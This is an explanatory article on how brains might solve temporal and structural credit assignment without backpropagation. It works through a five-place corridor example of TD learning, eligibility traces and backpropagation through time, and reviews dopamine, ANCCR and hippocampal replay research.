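# Credit assignment through episodic memory: can brains carry value back over stored experience without backpropagation?

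## The credit assignment problem and what backpropagation does

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier events, actions or connections were responsible for an outcome. It comes up whenever a learner does many things before finding out how well they went. Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, give the example of a cook who tastes a dish only after finishing the recipe and, if it is bad, must work out which step spoiled it. Marvin Minsky described the problem in 1961. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare six later restatements and find that they agree on the informal idea, but that the mathematical definition of credit remains unsettled.

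An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by adjustable connections, or weights. Most large networks learn by backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards layer by layer from an error at the output, computing how each weight affected it. In a survey of the field, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) conclude that network designs have multiplied, but training the largest systems still relies on backpropagation and its close relatives. Animals and people can learn from rewards that arrive late, but researchers dispute whether their brains do anything like backpropagation. The version of backpropagation that reaches back through time is the hardest to imagine in a brain. Episodic memory, the memory for particular experiences, is one candidate to replace it. These memories form quickly, often after a single occurrence. A brain could in principle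 reactivate a stored episode once the outcome arrives and revise the value of what it recalls.

### A corridor with a reward at the end

Suppose a corridor has five places, s1 to s5. A rat enters at s1, walks to the far end, and gets a reward of 1 on leaving s5. It gets no reward anywhere else. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward, call each place a state.

The return from a state is the total reward that follows it, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the return is 1 from s5, 0.9 from s4, 0.81 from s3, 0.729 from s2 and 0.656 from s1. The value of a state is its expected return. Nothing in this corridor is random, so each state's value equals its return. If the reward came on only half the walks, every value would halve.

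Suppose the rat starts with all its estimates at zero. It could wait until the walk is over and then move each estimate some fraction of the way towards the return that actually followed. With a fraction of one half, s1 would go from 0 to 0.328 after a single walk. This works, but the rat has to remember where it has been until the reward comes. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), sets against it a method that needs no waiting, which updates each state as soon as the rat reaches the next one:

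V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the rat has just left, s′ the state it has entered, r the reward it got on the way, and α a step size between 0 and 1. This formula is the value backup. The term in square brackets is the reward prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value the rat expected. Subramanian and colleagues report that neuroscientists have found signals resembling this error in midbrain dopamine neurons, which is one reason the formula matters outside computer science.

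The update uses V(s′), which is itself an estimate. Learning an estimate from a later estimate, without waiting for the final outcome, is called bootstrapping. The textbook's chapter on the method, *Temporal-Difference Learning*, gives the example of a driver who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. After 25 minutes the driver is stuck in traffic and estimates that the rest will take another 25. The driver can raise the original estimate towards 50 minutes immediately, before the trip ends.

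Bootstrapping has a price, and the corridor shows it. These are the rat's estimates after each of its first five walks, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9:

| After walk | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.450 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.137 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
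| True value | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

Value moves back one state per walk. On the first walk, the rat leaves s4 while s5's value is still zero, so s4's value stays at zero too. On the second walk, the same thing happens to s3, and so on back along the corridor. In a corridor of a hundred states, s1's value would stay at zero for ninety-nine walks.

If the estimates stay fixed during a walk, the waiting method's error at a state equals the discounted sum of all the prediction errors from that state onwards. On the first walk the five prediction errors are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the sum at s1 is 0.9⁴ × 1 = 0.656, which is the whole return. The prediction errors therefore contain everything the waiting method uses, but the one-step backup has no way to carry the error at s5 back to the places the rat has already left.

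### Backpropagation

A table with one entry per place works for five places, but it is useless to a learner that hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice. Such a learner needs to generalise, and a network does this because many states share its weights. But then any of those weights might be responsible for a wrong estimate, whereas in a table the error is in a single entry.

Suppose a small network estimates the value of s5. It has one input, equal to 1 when the rat is at s5, then two hidden units, then one output. The weights from the input to the hidden units are 0.5 and 1, and the weights from the hidden units to the output are 2 and −1. For simplicity, each unit outputs the sum of its weighted inputs. The hidden units take the values 0.5 and 1, and the output is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0. The target is 1, so the error (output minus target) is −1.

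Backpropagation then works from the output back to the input. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which half the squared error grows as the weight increases. For each output weight, the gradient is the error times the activity of the hidden unit behind it, which gives −0.5 and −1. For each hidden unit, the algorithm multiplies the error by the weight linking the unit to the output, which gives −2 and +1. Multiplying these by the input of 1 gives the gradients of the two input weights, also −2 and +1. Moving every weight by a tenth of its gradient in the opposite direction changes the input weights to 0.7 and 0.9 and the output weights to 2.05 and −0.9. The network's output rises from 0 to 0.625.

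The two input weights carry the same input and contribute to the same error, but the first has to rise and the second has to fall, because the second hidden unit has a negative connection to the output. A single message to the whole network that the answer was too low would push the second weight the wrong way. Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, in *Backpropagation and the brain*, describe the same problem in the cortex, where synapses are embedded in many-layered circuits and the effect of any one synapse on behaviour is hard to determine.

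The same rule applies in larger networks, except that each unit's response usually follows a curve, so the algorithm also multiplies by the slope of that curve. It computes a layer's error by sending the next layer's error back through the same weights used in the forward direction and scaling it by these slopes. One of the main biological objections to the algorithm is that the backward path must use the forward weights.

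*Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) describes a cruder way to get the same gradients, called "twiddle". It changes one weight slightly, keeps the change if the result improves and reverses it otherwise, then moves on to the next weight. This is practical with four weights, but with a billion it takes a billion trials to adjust each weight once, while backpropagation needs only one forward pass and one backward pass.

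### Backpropagation through time

If a lamp is added at s1 and the reward comes only on walks where it was lit, lit and unlit walks still look identical from s2 to s5. A rat that values places by what it sees there will settle on an average value for s5 and never improve on it. Wang and Halassa (2021) point out in *Thalamocortical contribution to solving credit assignment in neural systems* that value backups assume the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. When they also depend on earlier events, the learner needs a memory of those events.

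A recurrent network has such a memory because its new state at every step depends on both the new input and its previous state. The smallest example is a network with a single unit, and here we let that unit's state be half its previous state plus the input. The lamp gives an input of 1 at s1, and there is no input afterwards. The state at s5 is the network's estimate of the reward, which should be 1 on this walk.

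| Place | State, going forward | Error signal, coming back | Signal × previous state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | −0.059 | 0 |
| s2 | 0.5 | −0.117 | −0.117 |
| s3 | 0.25 | −0.234 | −0.117 |
| s4 | 0.125 | −0.469 | −0.117 |
| s5 | 0.0625 | −0.9375 | −0.117 |

The second column reads downwards and the third upwards. The lamp's trace has faded to 0.0625 by s5, so the error there is −0.9375. Backpropagation through time carries that error back, multiplying it by the recurrent weight, 0.5, at each step. The last column sums to −0.469, which is the gradient for the recurrent weight. The gradient for the weight from the lamp is the signal that reaches s1, −0.059.

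Two demands of the method are visible in this table. Each entry in the last column multiplies the signal at one place by the state the network was in at the place before, so the network must have kept every one of its past states. And the signal at s4 comes from the signal at s5, the one at s3 from s4, so the calculation can only go in reverse. Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026), in *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, give the general form:

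dhₜ/dW = ∂hₜ/∂W + (∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁)(dhₜ₋₁/dW)

A weight W affects the present state hₜ directly and through the previous state, which it affected in the same two ways, and so on back to the start. Backpropagation therefore needs more storage as the history gets longer. *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2023) gives the storage as the number of steps times the number of units, so a network of a thousand units run for ten thousand steps has to store ten million numbers.

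Engineers have several ways to reduce the computing resources this takes, but each has a drawback. The most common is truncation, which sends the signal back only a fixed number of steps. If the signal stopped at s3 in the corridor, the weight from the lamp would never change. The recurrent weight would still get some of its gradient. Elsayed and colleagues note that this is why a network with even one-step truncation can sometimes learn longer dependencies indirectly, so long as its state happens to preserve the information.

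Another way is to store less and recompute the rest. One scheme in *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation Through Time* (2016) divides a sequence of t steps into √t segments and stores only the states at the segment boundaries, plus those inside the segment being processed. For ten thousand steps, it stores about two hundred states instead of ten thousand and needs roughly one extra forward pass. The backward pass still goes through the steps in reverse order.

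Real-time recurrent learning computes the gradient without going back over the sequence. It updates dhₜ/dW at every step, so the gradient is ready when the outcome comes. But dhₜ/dW has an entry for every pair of a unit and a weight, and according to *On the Variance of Unbiased Online Recurrent Optimization* (2019), its storage grows with the cube of the number of units. A thousand fully connected units need about a billion numbers. On those figures, backpropagation through time takes less storage until the sequence passes a million steps.

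For a brain, such a record could be very long. Ke, Goyal and colleagues (2018) made a rough estimate in *Sparse Attentive Backtracking*. If one step lasts as long as the interval between two eye movements, 200 to 300 milliseconds, then learning from something that happened 100 days ago would mean running back through more than 42 million steps. Small errors also add up over that many steps. The signal in the table halves at each step, and it would double with a recurrent weight of 2. This hardly matters over five places, but over millions of steps the signal vanishes or explodes.

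### When and where

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which past moment deserves the credit, and structural credit assignment is the problem of working out which connections in a network should change. Prince, Eyono and colleagues (2021), in *Current State and Future Directions for Learning in Biological Recurrent Neural Networks*, stress that brains have to solve both because they are full of loops. Wang and Halassa add a third kind, contextual credit assignment. For example, an American in London learns to look right before crossing the road, but should not unlearn looking left at home.

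Backpropagation through time handles "when" and "where" with one operation, which makes them easy to confuse. It unrolls the recurrent network into a deep one, with a copy of the units for each step, and treats the past as more layers. The corridor example separates the two. In the table of values, credit moved from s5 back to s1 without any gradient, though slowly. This was possible because each state had its own entry, so it was clear which number to change. If a network produces the values, the backup at s4 on the second walk still gives a clear error (the estimate is too low by 0.45), but it doesn't determine which weights should change.

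So the question of learning without backpropagation has two parts, whether credit can cross time without gradients and whether the right weights can change without gradients. A yes to one is not evidence for the other. Many artificial agents use value backups to carry credit across time but still rely on ordinary backpropagation inside the network. Equilibrium propagation, in which a network settles into a stable state and each connection learns from local activity, can supply a learning signal to the right places without a separate backward pass. But, as *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) observes, it does not affect how far back in time that signal can reach.

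The same paper reviews several such local rules and finds none that bridges longer delays than backpropagation through time does. That is a fair summary of progress on assigning credit over time if we consider only gradients and their local approximations. Stored episodes may offer another way to do it, and the case for them starts with the biology of one part of the brain.

### The hippocampus and replay

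The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe. People with damage to it have wide-ranging trouble with autobiographical memory. In *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018) describe the hippocampus as particularly important for learning about events and places from a single experience. When memories are stored this quickly, new ones can easily overwrite old ones. According to a long-standing theory, the hippocampus later passes its contents to the slower-learning cortex.

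Many hippocampal neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location. In the corridor, one group of cells would fire at s1, another at s2 and so on, so the groups would fire in sequence as the animal walked from end to end. Both rodents and bats have place cells. In recordings from six fruit bats, *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats* classed 990 of the 1,386 neurons active in flight as place cells.

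When the animal stops or sleeps, its hippocampus produces sharp-wave ripples, bursts of fast activity that last about a tenth of a second. In the 1990s Wilson and McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 place cells at a time while rats foraged and while they slept before and after. Cells that had fired together during foraging fired together again in the sleep that followed, mostly during ripples, though they had not done so in the sleep before. Later work established that whole sequences return, which neuroscientists now call replay. A typical event lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and runs about twenty times faster than the original experience, so a five-second walk down the corridor would go by in a quarter of a second. Replay happens in sleep and in waking pauses, for example while a rat eats its reward. The sequence can run in its original order, s1 to s5, or in reverse.

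Researchers identify a replay by decoding it. They cut a burst of activity into slices of about ten milliseconds, use the spikes in each slice to compute the animal's most probable position, and check whether these positions form a path. Then they shuffle the data a hundred times or more to see how often chance alone produces an equally good path. The number of replays they find depends on how strict the shuffle is, and *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* still lists detection among the field's open problems. The paper also says that the precise functions of replay remain to be determined, although studies have now reported it in people as well.

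Replay can occur without ripples, although the two are often treated as the same thing. Most detection methods begin by searching for ripples or bursts of firing, which partly explains why the two seem to coincide. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, re-analysed recordings from three rats without that requirement, and about 20% of the replays they found had neither a ripple nor a burst. *The hippocampus as a generative model* reviews evidence that replay can also depict sequences the animal has never experienced. A rat that updated its values from replay would therefore sometimes learn from routes it had never taken.

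### Early proposals

In the second half of the 2010s, researchers in machine learning and theoretical neuroscience began to propose that memory might stand in for gradients through time. Marblestone and colleagues suggested that memory systems could "spatialize" temporal credit assignment. If a network stores everything by default, it doesn't need to learn what to store, so no error has to travel back to the moment of storage. It only has to learn what to retrieve, and it retrieves when the outcome is available. Elsayed and colleagues have since built a network that works in nearly this way. It writes its inputs to memory by a fixed rule, learns mainly how to read them, and sends gradients back a single step. It almost always succeeded in a T-shaped maze with delayed rewards.

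Ke and colleagues started from an everyday experience. A driver hears an odd pop on the highway and thinks nothing of it. Later, at a petrol station, the driver sees a flat tyre and at once remembers the pop, without mentally retracing the drive. In their algorithm, the network's present state similarly picks out a few relevant past states, and the error goes straight to them. They thought hippocampal replay might do something like backpropagation through time over short spans, and proposed reminding as the mechanism for long ones. The algorithm still relies on gradients, because the error it sends to each recalled state is a gradient, and it runs ordinary truncated backpropagation around that state.

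*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018) presents Temporal Value Transport, an algorithm inspired by human "mental time travel." When the agent's attention at a rewarded moment falls on a stored moment from much earlier, the algorithm credits the earlier action with the later value. It carries back an amount of expected reward, not a derivative. In the corridor, this would be like adding the value of s5 directly to s1 and leaving s2, s3 and s4 unchanged. The agent contains a deep network, and backpropagation still computes the changes to its weights.

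## Learning from delayed reward without replaying the past

In the corridor, one-step backups left s1 at zero for four walks and brought it to only 0.021 on the fifth. The rat had been through s1 every time, but when the reward arrived, nothing marked s1 as somewhere it had just been. An eligibility trace is such a mark. Each place gets one extra number, which rises by 1 when the rat leaves the place and shrinks at every later step. Every prediction error then changes every place, in proportion to its trace:

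V(s) ← V(s) + αδe(s)

Here δ is the reward prediction error and e(s) is the trace of place s, which shrinks by a factor γλ per step. The new parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly traces fade. With γ = λ = 0.9, a trace keeps 0.81 of its size at each step. The rat leaves s5 four steps after it leaves s1, so the trace of s1 is 0.81⁴ ≈ 0.43 when the reward comes. The prediction error of 1 then raises all five places at once. With α = 0.5 as before:

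| Place | Trace at the reward | Value after one walk | Value after two walks | One-step value after two walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.430 | 0.215 | 0.371 | 0 |
| s2 | 0.531 | 0.266 | 0.443 | 0 |
| s3 | 0.656 | 0.328 | 0.529 | 0 |
| s4 | 0.810 | 0.405 | 0.630 | 0.225 |
| s5 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

After two walks, s1 has more than half its true value of 0.656.

This method is called TD(λ), where TD stands for temporal difference. At λ = 0, a trace vanishes after one step, so the method reduces to the one-step backup. At λ = 1, the trace of s1 at the reward is 0.9⁴ = 0.656, and the value of s1 after one walk is 0.328, the same value the rat got in the previous section by waiting until the end of the walk. Long traces are not always better. If the reward came on only half the walks, long traces would push the value of s1 up or down by a large amount after each walk, whereas a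 one-step backup only moves it towards the estimate for s2, which already averages over many walks.

Traces need very little memory. The rat keeps one number per place, has no record of the order in which it visited them, and never replays its path backwards. Any theory in which the brain assigns credit by recalling the past therefore has to explain some learning that fading traces cannot.

### How long a trace can last

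In a brain, a trace would presumably fade with time, regardless of how many places the animal passed. Suppose the rat spends one second at each place and its traces have a decay constant of one second, falling to 37% of their size every second. The trace of s1 is then under 2% when the reward comes. After ten seconds a trace is down to about 0.005%, so the rat would need some 22,000 rewards at that delay to learn as much as from one immediate reward.

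Experiments suggest that real synapses work in a similar way. Activity at a synapse can leave a short-lived chemical trace, and the synapse changes strength only if a signal such as dopamine arrives before the trace fades. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, reviewed experiments in the cortex, the hippocampus and the striatum, a region central to reward learning, and concluded that they support traces lasting seconds. In *Reinforcement determines the timing dependence of corticostriatal synaptic plasticity in vivo*, connections from the cortex to the striatum in living animals grew stronger when reinforcement began one second after the paired activity, but not when rewarding brain stimulation came on its own after two seconds.

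Animals can learn over longer delays than that. According to *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens*, licking and lever pressing typically allow delays of one to three seconds, but approach behaviour allows 10 to 60 seconds, and animals can learn to avoid a taste that is followed by illness hours later. A two-second trace can contribute to learning over a minute if the animal passes recognisable places on the way, since bootstrapping can carry value back from each place to the one before it. Bootstrapping does not help if the delay is featureless, or if the places look the same whether or not the crucial event happened, as with the lamp in the corridor.

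A longer decay constant preserves more credit for earlier events, but it still favors recent ones. With a constant of ten seconds, an act that earned a reward ten seconds later keeps 37% of its trace, while an irrelevant act one second before the reward keeps 90% and so gets more than twice the credit. Only repetition can separate the two, and only if the irrelevant events vary from one occasion to the next.

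Raharison Ralambomihanta, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, propose a trace that rises before it falls. Activity at a synapse feeds the first stage of a chain. Each stage leaks away at the same rate and feeds the next, as in a cascade of chemical reactions, and the synapse uses only the last stage. A time t after a brief event, that stage is proportional to

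tⁿ⁻¹e⁻ᵃᵗ

where n is the number of stages and a is the leak rate. It peaks at t = (n − 1)/a. With one stage this is the ordinary trace, which is largest immediately after the event. Adding stages while keeping the peak in the same place makes it narrower.

Suppose a chain has ten stages and its trace peaks ten seconds after an event. When an error signal arrives, an event from one second earlier has about three millionths of the peak weight, which solves the problem of crediting the latest act. An event from five seconds earlier still has 18%, and one from fifteen seconds earlier has 43%, so some credit goes to the wrong events. The more serious limit is that the chain suits only one delay. If the reward comes three seconds after the event, the trace is at 1% of its peak. Some synapses do appear to have preferred delays. Raharison Ralambomihanta and colleagues cite experiments in which the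 change was greatest at a delay of 120 milliseconds in the cerebellum and two seconds in the striatum.

They tested the idea on networks that saw a new image every 200 milliseconds and received the error for each image late. On handwritten digits, ordinary traces worked well up to a delay of two seconds, or ten images, and broke down from four seconds. Cascading traces kept accuracy high up to ten seconds, or 50 images. On small colour photographs, ordinary traces did worse at every delay tested, and more stages generally helped. But in a simplified version of Space Invaders, even the best cascading trace reached at most half the score of a perfect memory at the shortest delay. The researchers suspect that mixing neighbouring moments does the most harm in complex tasks where successive inputs depend on one another.

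Raharison Ralambomihanta and colleagues also simulated chemical messengers that travel back along nerve fibres and take two minutes per layer, and they report that cascading traces can handle these delays. All these tests concern the timing of credit. The simulations computed the errors explicitly, and the trace only had to preserve the right activity until the error arrived.

Another proposal leaves the traces short and speeds up the experience instead. While a rat runs, its hippocampus has a strong theta rhythm of five to ten cycles a second. In each cycle, the position decoded from its place cells sweeps from behind the animal to ahead of it. George (2023), in *Theta Sequences as Eligibility Traces*, argues that these sweeps let a neuron that can hold a trace for only about ten milliseconds cover a longer period of the animal's movement. The period is longer by a factor equal to the speed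 of the sweep divided by the speed of the animal. If the sweeps move at 2 to 10 metres a second and the animal at 10 centimetres a second, the factor is 20 to 100, so a ten-millisecond trace covers 0.2 to 1 second of movement.

George simulated an animal circling a two-metre track with one reward on it. With slow theta sweeps, value spread back from the reward over many laps, but with fast sweeps it appeared along the whole track at nearly the same time, as it does with long traces. This change occurred within the range of sweep speeds found in real rodents. The simulation had small errors, probably because each sweep ends with a jump back to a place behind the animal, which doesn't match any real movement. No one has shown that animals learn this way, and even if they do, a one-second trace is still far shorter than a minute. Unlike replay, theta sweeps happen while the animal is moving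 and stay close to its location.

### Dopamine and the moving prediction error

TD(λ) still needs a prediction error, and dopamine is the leading candidate for that signal in the brain. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* describes the classic finding that dopamine cells in the midbrain respond strongly to an unexpected reward early in training. With training, the response transfers to the earliest cue that predicts the reward. *Tamping Ramping* describes the same pattern in measurements of dopamine concentration in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum.

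The dopamine response shifts gradually from the reward to the cue that predicts it. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, recorded dopamine fibres in 13 mice as they learned that an odour meant a 75% chance of water. At first the fibres responded strongly to the water and weakly to the odour. Over five daily sessions, the response to the water shrank and the response to the odour grew.

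The prediction errors between the cue and the reward are more informative. In the corridor with one-step backups, the largest error is at s5 on the first two walks, at s4 on the third and fourth, and at s3 on the fifth, so a hump of error travels backwards. With γ = λ = 0.9 there is hardly any hump. On the second walk the error at s5 is 0.5 and the errors at the four earlier places are all below 0.05, because those places already have value. A dopamine signal that travels back through the delay suggests short traces and a lot of bootstrapping. One that grows at the cue without travelling through the delay suggests long traces, or something other than TD learning.

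Some researchers regard the backward movement of the dopamine response from reward to cue as well established. However, *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* reports that in the ventral striatum of mice, the response to a predicted reward fell within a single session, while the response to the predictive odour took weeks of training to grow. Simple TD models do not easily explain this difference in timing, because the same expectation drives both changes in those models.

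### Reward cells that shift backwards

In *Correlates of reward-predictive value in learning-related hippocampal neural activity*, Okatan (2009) looked for similar movement in the hippocampus by fitting a TD model to recordings from two monkeys learning which of four locations went with each picture. In some cells, activity changed first near the time of the reward, and the change then spread back towards the time the picture appeared, as it did in the model's value estimate.

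In *Predictive coding of reward in the hippocampus*, Yaghoubi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) followed individual cells for much longer. They used head-mounted microscopes to image CA1, the hippocampus's main output region, in seven mice over several weeks, recording about 500 neurons in a typical session. A mouse touched a lit square on a screen, waited at least two seconds, and then saw two squares. It had to touch the one that had not been lit before and run to the back of the box for milkshake. When a mouse became good at the task, the researchers lengthened the delay, which let them separate the effect of experience from that of performance.

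About 8.5% of cells responded to the reward, and their share fell over the sessions whether or not the mouse's performance improved. The share responding to the choice or to the run for the reward rose. The researchers tracked 225 reward cells across sessions in six of the seven mice. Of these, 47 (21%) fired progressively earlier relative to the reward, compared with the 5% expected by chance. In later sessions, 28 of the 47 fired early enough to count as run or choice cells. Reward cells shifted to firing later no more often than expected by chance.

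Mistaking a cell for its neighbour from one day to the next could create a false backward shift. To test this, the researchers deliberately swapped in nearby cells, and the shift weakened as they swapped more. However, most reward cells showed no significant backward shift, and part of the decline in reward coding came from cells that fired less.

The team then built a TD model of the stretch from choice to reward. It has 1,000 simulated place cells spread evenly along a line, and its value estimate is a weighted sum of their activity. In the corridor, learning changed only the values. In this model the prediction error changes both the weights and the places where the cells fire. The centre cᵢ of cell i's field moves according to

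Δcᵢ ∝ δ wᵢ φᵢ(s)(s − cᵢ)/σ²

where s is the animal's position, φᵢ(s) is the cell's activity there, wᵢ is its weight in the value estimate and σ is the width of the field. When the error and the weight are both positive, the field moves towards wherever the animal is at that moment. Early on the error is at the reward, so fields gather there. As the error travels back, they follow it. The model thus reproduces both an early crowding of fields around the reward and a slow decline afterwards. The backward shift disappears when the discount factor is below 0.1, because then the value of the next state hardly enters the error.

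The rule for moving the centres comes from differentiating the squared error through the weight wᵢ, so the change in each cell depends on the strength of its outgoing connection. This is backpropagation through one layer, and it has the same biological difficulty as the full algorithm. Yaghoubi and colleagues call for more plausible models that go beyond backpropagation. Their model carries credit across time without gradients but still needs a gradient to determine how each field should move.

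The results leave the role of replay open. The researchers did not analyse replay, and their model has none. It learns only from simulated runs towards the reward, so ordinary online learning alone can produce a backward shift like the one in the data. But the mice paused between trials and had about a day between sessions, and reactivation at those times could have caused a shift in the same direction. A shift that takes weeks also cannot explain how an animal learns from a handful of rewards.

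### Predicting forwards or looking back

All the models so far learn forwards, from what usually follows a cue. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that animals learn backwards, from what usually comes before a reward. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times, a reward follows ten of those tones, and no reward comes without the tone. The forward (prospective) association is weak, because only 10% of tones lead to a reward. The backward (retrospective) association is perfect, because the tone precedes every reward. An animal that has learned the backward association can use Bayes' rule to work out the forward one, by multiplying the backward figure by the number of rewards per tone: 1 × 10/100 = 0.1.

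Their algorithm, adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), takes the strength of each cue's trace when a reward arrives and subtracts that cue's average trace. A cue that consistently precedes rewards more than chance would predict counts as a possible cause. In ANCCR, dopamine signals that an event's cause is worth finding, and the size of the signal is not a prediction error. The algorithm looks back in time using eligibility traces, without replaying any episode.

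Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which the two theories disagree. In one, mice new to experiments received drops of sugar solution at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response to the sugar rose in every animal, although the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop. Under the prediction-error account, the response should have been largest at first and then fallen a little as the mice came to expect sugar in that setting. In another test, the researchers lengthened the delay between a tone and its reward from three seconds to nine. The mice soon learned the new delay, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. It should have shrunk under the same account, because a later reward has less value.

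A third kind of test adds free rewards between trials. The cue still leads to a reward as often as before, but some rewards now come without the cue, which weakens the backward association. Jeong and colleagues found that the dopamine response to the cue fell faster than when they stopped giving the reward at all. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained rats on two cues for two different foods, then also gave one of the foods for free. The rats responded less to the cue for that food. TD learning can explain the weaker response if the time between trials has value of its own. Free rewards raise the value of waiting, so the cue is less of an improvement and causes a smaller prediction error.

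Qian and colleagues set out to separate the two explanations. They first trained 30 mice with odour A, which was followed by water 75% of the time, odour B, which never was, and blank trials. They then gave some of the mice water on 75% of the blank trials with no warning. Other mice received the same extra water after a new odour, C. In both groups the chance of water without odour A rose from 0 to 50%, so odour A now raised the chance of water by 25 percentage points instead of 75. The backward association between water and odour A weakened equally in both groups. Mice that got the water without warning licked less in response to odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. In mice that got the extra water after odour C, licking in response to odour A did not fall and the dopamine response fell only a little.

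ANCCR predicts nearly the same drop in both groups, because the cues and rewards occur at the same overall rates. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of its parameters, and none reproduced the observed pattern. TD models did better, but their predictions depended on how they represented the time between trials. A model with no value between trials predicted no change in either group, and one with perfect timing predicted a similar drop in both. The best model assumed that the mouse was unsure whether the next trial was close, but increasingly believed it was as time passed. Unannounced water raises the value of waiting by more, because it can arrive at any moment late in the wait, whereas a cue always comes before announced water. The licking fitted this model too. After odour B, mice in the unannounced group stopped licking and slowly started again as the next trial approached.

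The TD model succeeded with states that the researchers chose to make it work, which gave them a lot of freedom. To reduce that freedom, they trained a recurrent network on the prediction error, giving it only the odours and the water as input. The network matched the dopamine data and developed states similar to the ones the researchers had designed. But it learned by backpropagation, in batches, which they concede is biologically implausible. How a brain could learn such states is still an open question for the TD account.

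Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, reply that mice may have treated odours A and C as alike. If every reward still follows some odour, a general association between odours and water would protect A. In support, they note that mice in the Qian experiment learned odour C unusually fast. With this addition, ANCCR fits the results. The reply is reasonable, but it adds an assumption after the fact, much like the choice of states in TD learning.

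Their new experiments are harder for TD models to explain. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each brought sugar half the time. One group then heard A alone, without sugar, until they stopped licking in response. A second group also heard A without sugar, but mixed with trials in which B still brought sugar. When A brought sugar again, the first group recovered within a few trials, while the second was as slow as if it had never learned, and 40% of its mice never recovered. ANCCR predicts this difference because it updates the link between A and reward only when rewards arrive, and only the second group received rewards that A did not precede. Suppressing dopamine cells at the moment of B's reward protected the memory of A. The kind of recurrent network that Qian and colleagues had used failed to reproduce the difference. One older model, in which animals infer hidden contexts, reproduced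 it but could not explain the effect of suppressing dopamine.

The same laboratory has also questioned how TD models count experience. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught mice that a tone predicted sugar, with either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. Mice with the long gaps learned in about 9 trials and those with the short gaps in about 94, so both groups needed about the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 3.6 trials with long gaps and 36 with short ones. Standard TD models cannot predict this scaling because their step size α is fixed, whereas ANCCR can because its learning rate depends on the time between rewards. If the result carries over to the corridor, a rat that walked it once every ten minutes would need far fewer walks than one that walked it every minute.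 The tables count only walks, so they would not show this difference.

The memory-erasure study also tested the timing of the update with another group of mice. These mice had the same five daily sessions of tone A without sugar as the group that kept its memory. B was followed by sugar only afterwards, in separate sessions. These mice were also slow to relearn A, even though the rewards came more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to it. A reward can apparently change what an animal has learned about an absent cue, long after any trace lasting seconds has gone. ANCCR explains this without any recall of episodes, because it stores one number for how often a cue precedes a reward and lowers it each time a reward comes without that cue.

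## How reverse replay could carry value back along a remembered path

In 2006, David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported that a rat's hippocampus can replay in reverse the path the rat has just run. They recorded place cells in four rats that ran back and forth on a straight track. When a rat stopped at the end, the cells that had fired along the way fired again in the opposite order, during sharp-wave ripples and within a fraction of a second. The track was new to two of the rats, and the published examples from both begin with the first lap. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* concludes that a single run changes the hippocampus enough to make this possible, so the path need not be habitual. Csicsvari, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *Place-selective firing contributes to the reverse-order reactivation of CA1 pyramidal cells*, found a similar reversal in animals exploring an open field.

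Foster and Wilson offered a simple explanation for the reversed order. Each place cell that fires during the run becomes a little easier to excite afterwards. When the rat stands at s5, the cells for s5 receive the strongest input, those for s4 somewhat less, and those for s1 the least. Strong inhibition normally keeps all but the s5 cells quiet. During a ripple the inhibition drops and the other cells start to fire, beginning with those for the places nearest the rat. A rat carried straight to s5 would show no replay, because the cells for the earlier places would not have the extra excitability. On this account, the hippocampus need not have stored the order of the path. In a corridor, distance from the rat matches the order of visit, but on a route that loops back on itself the two would differ.

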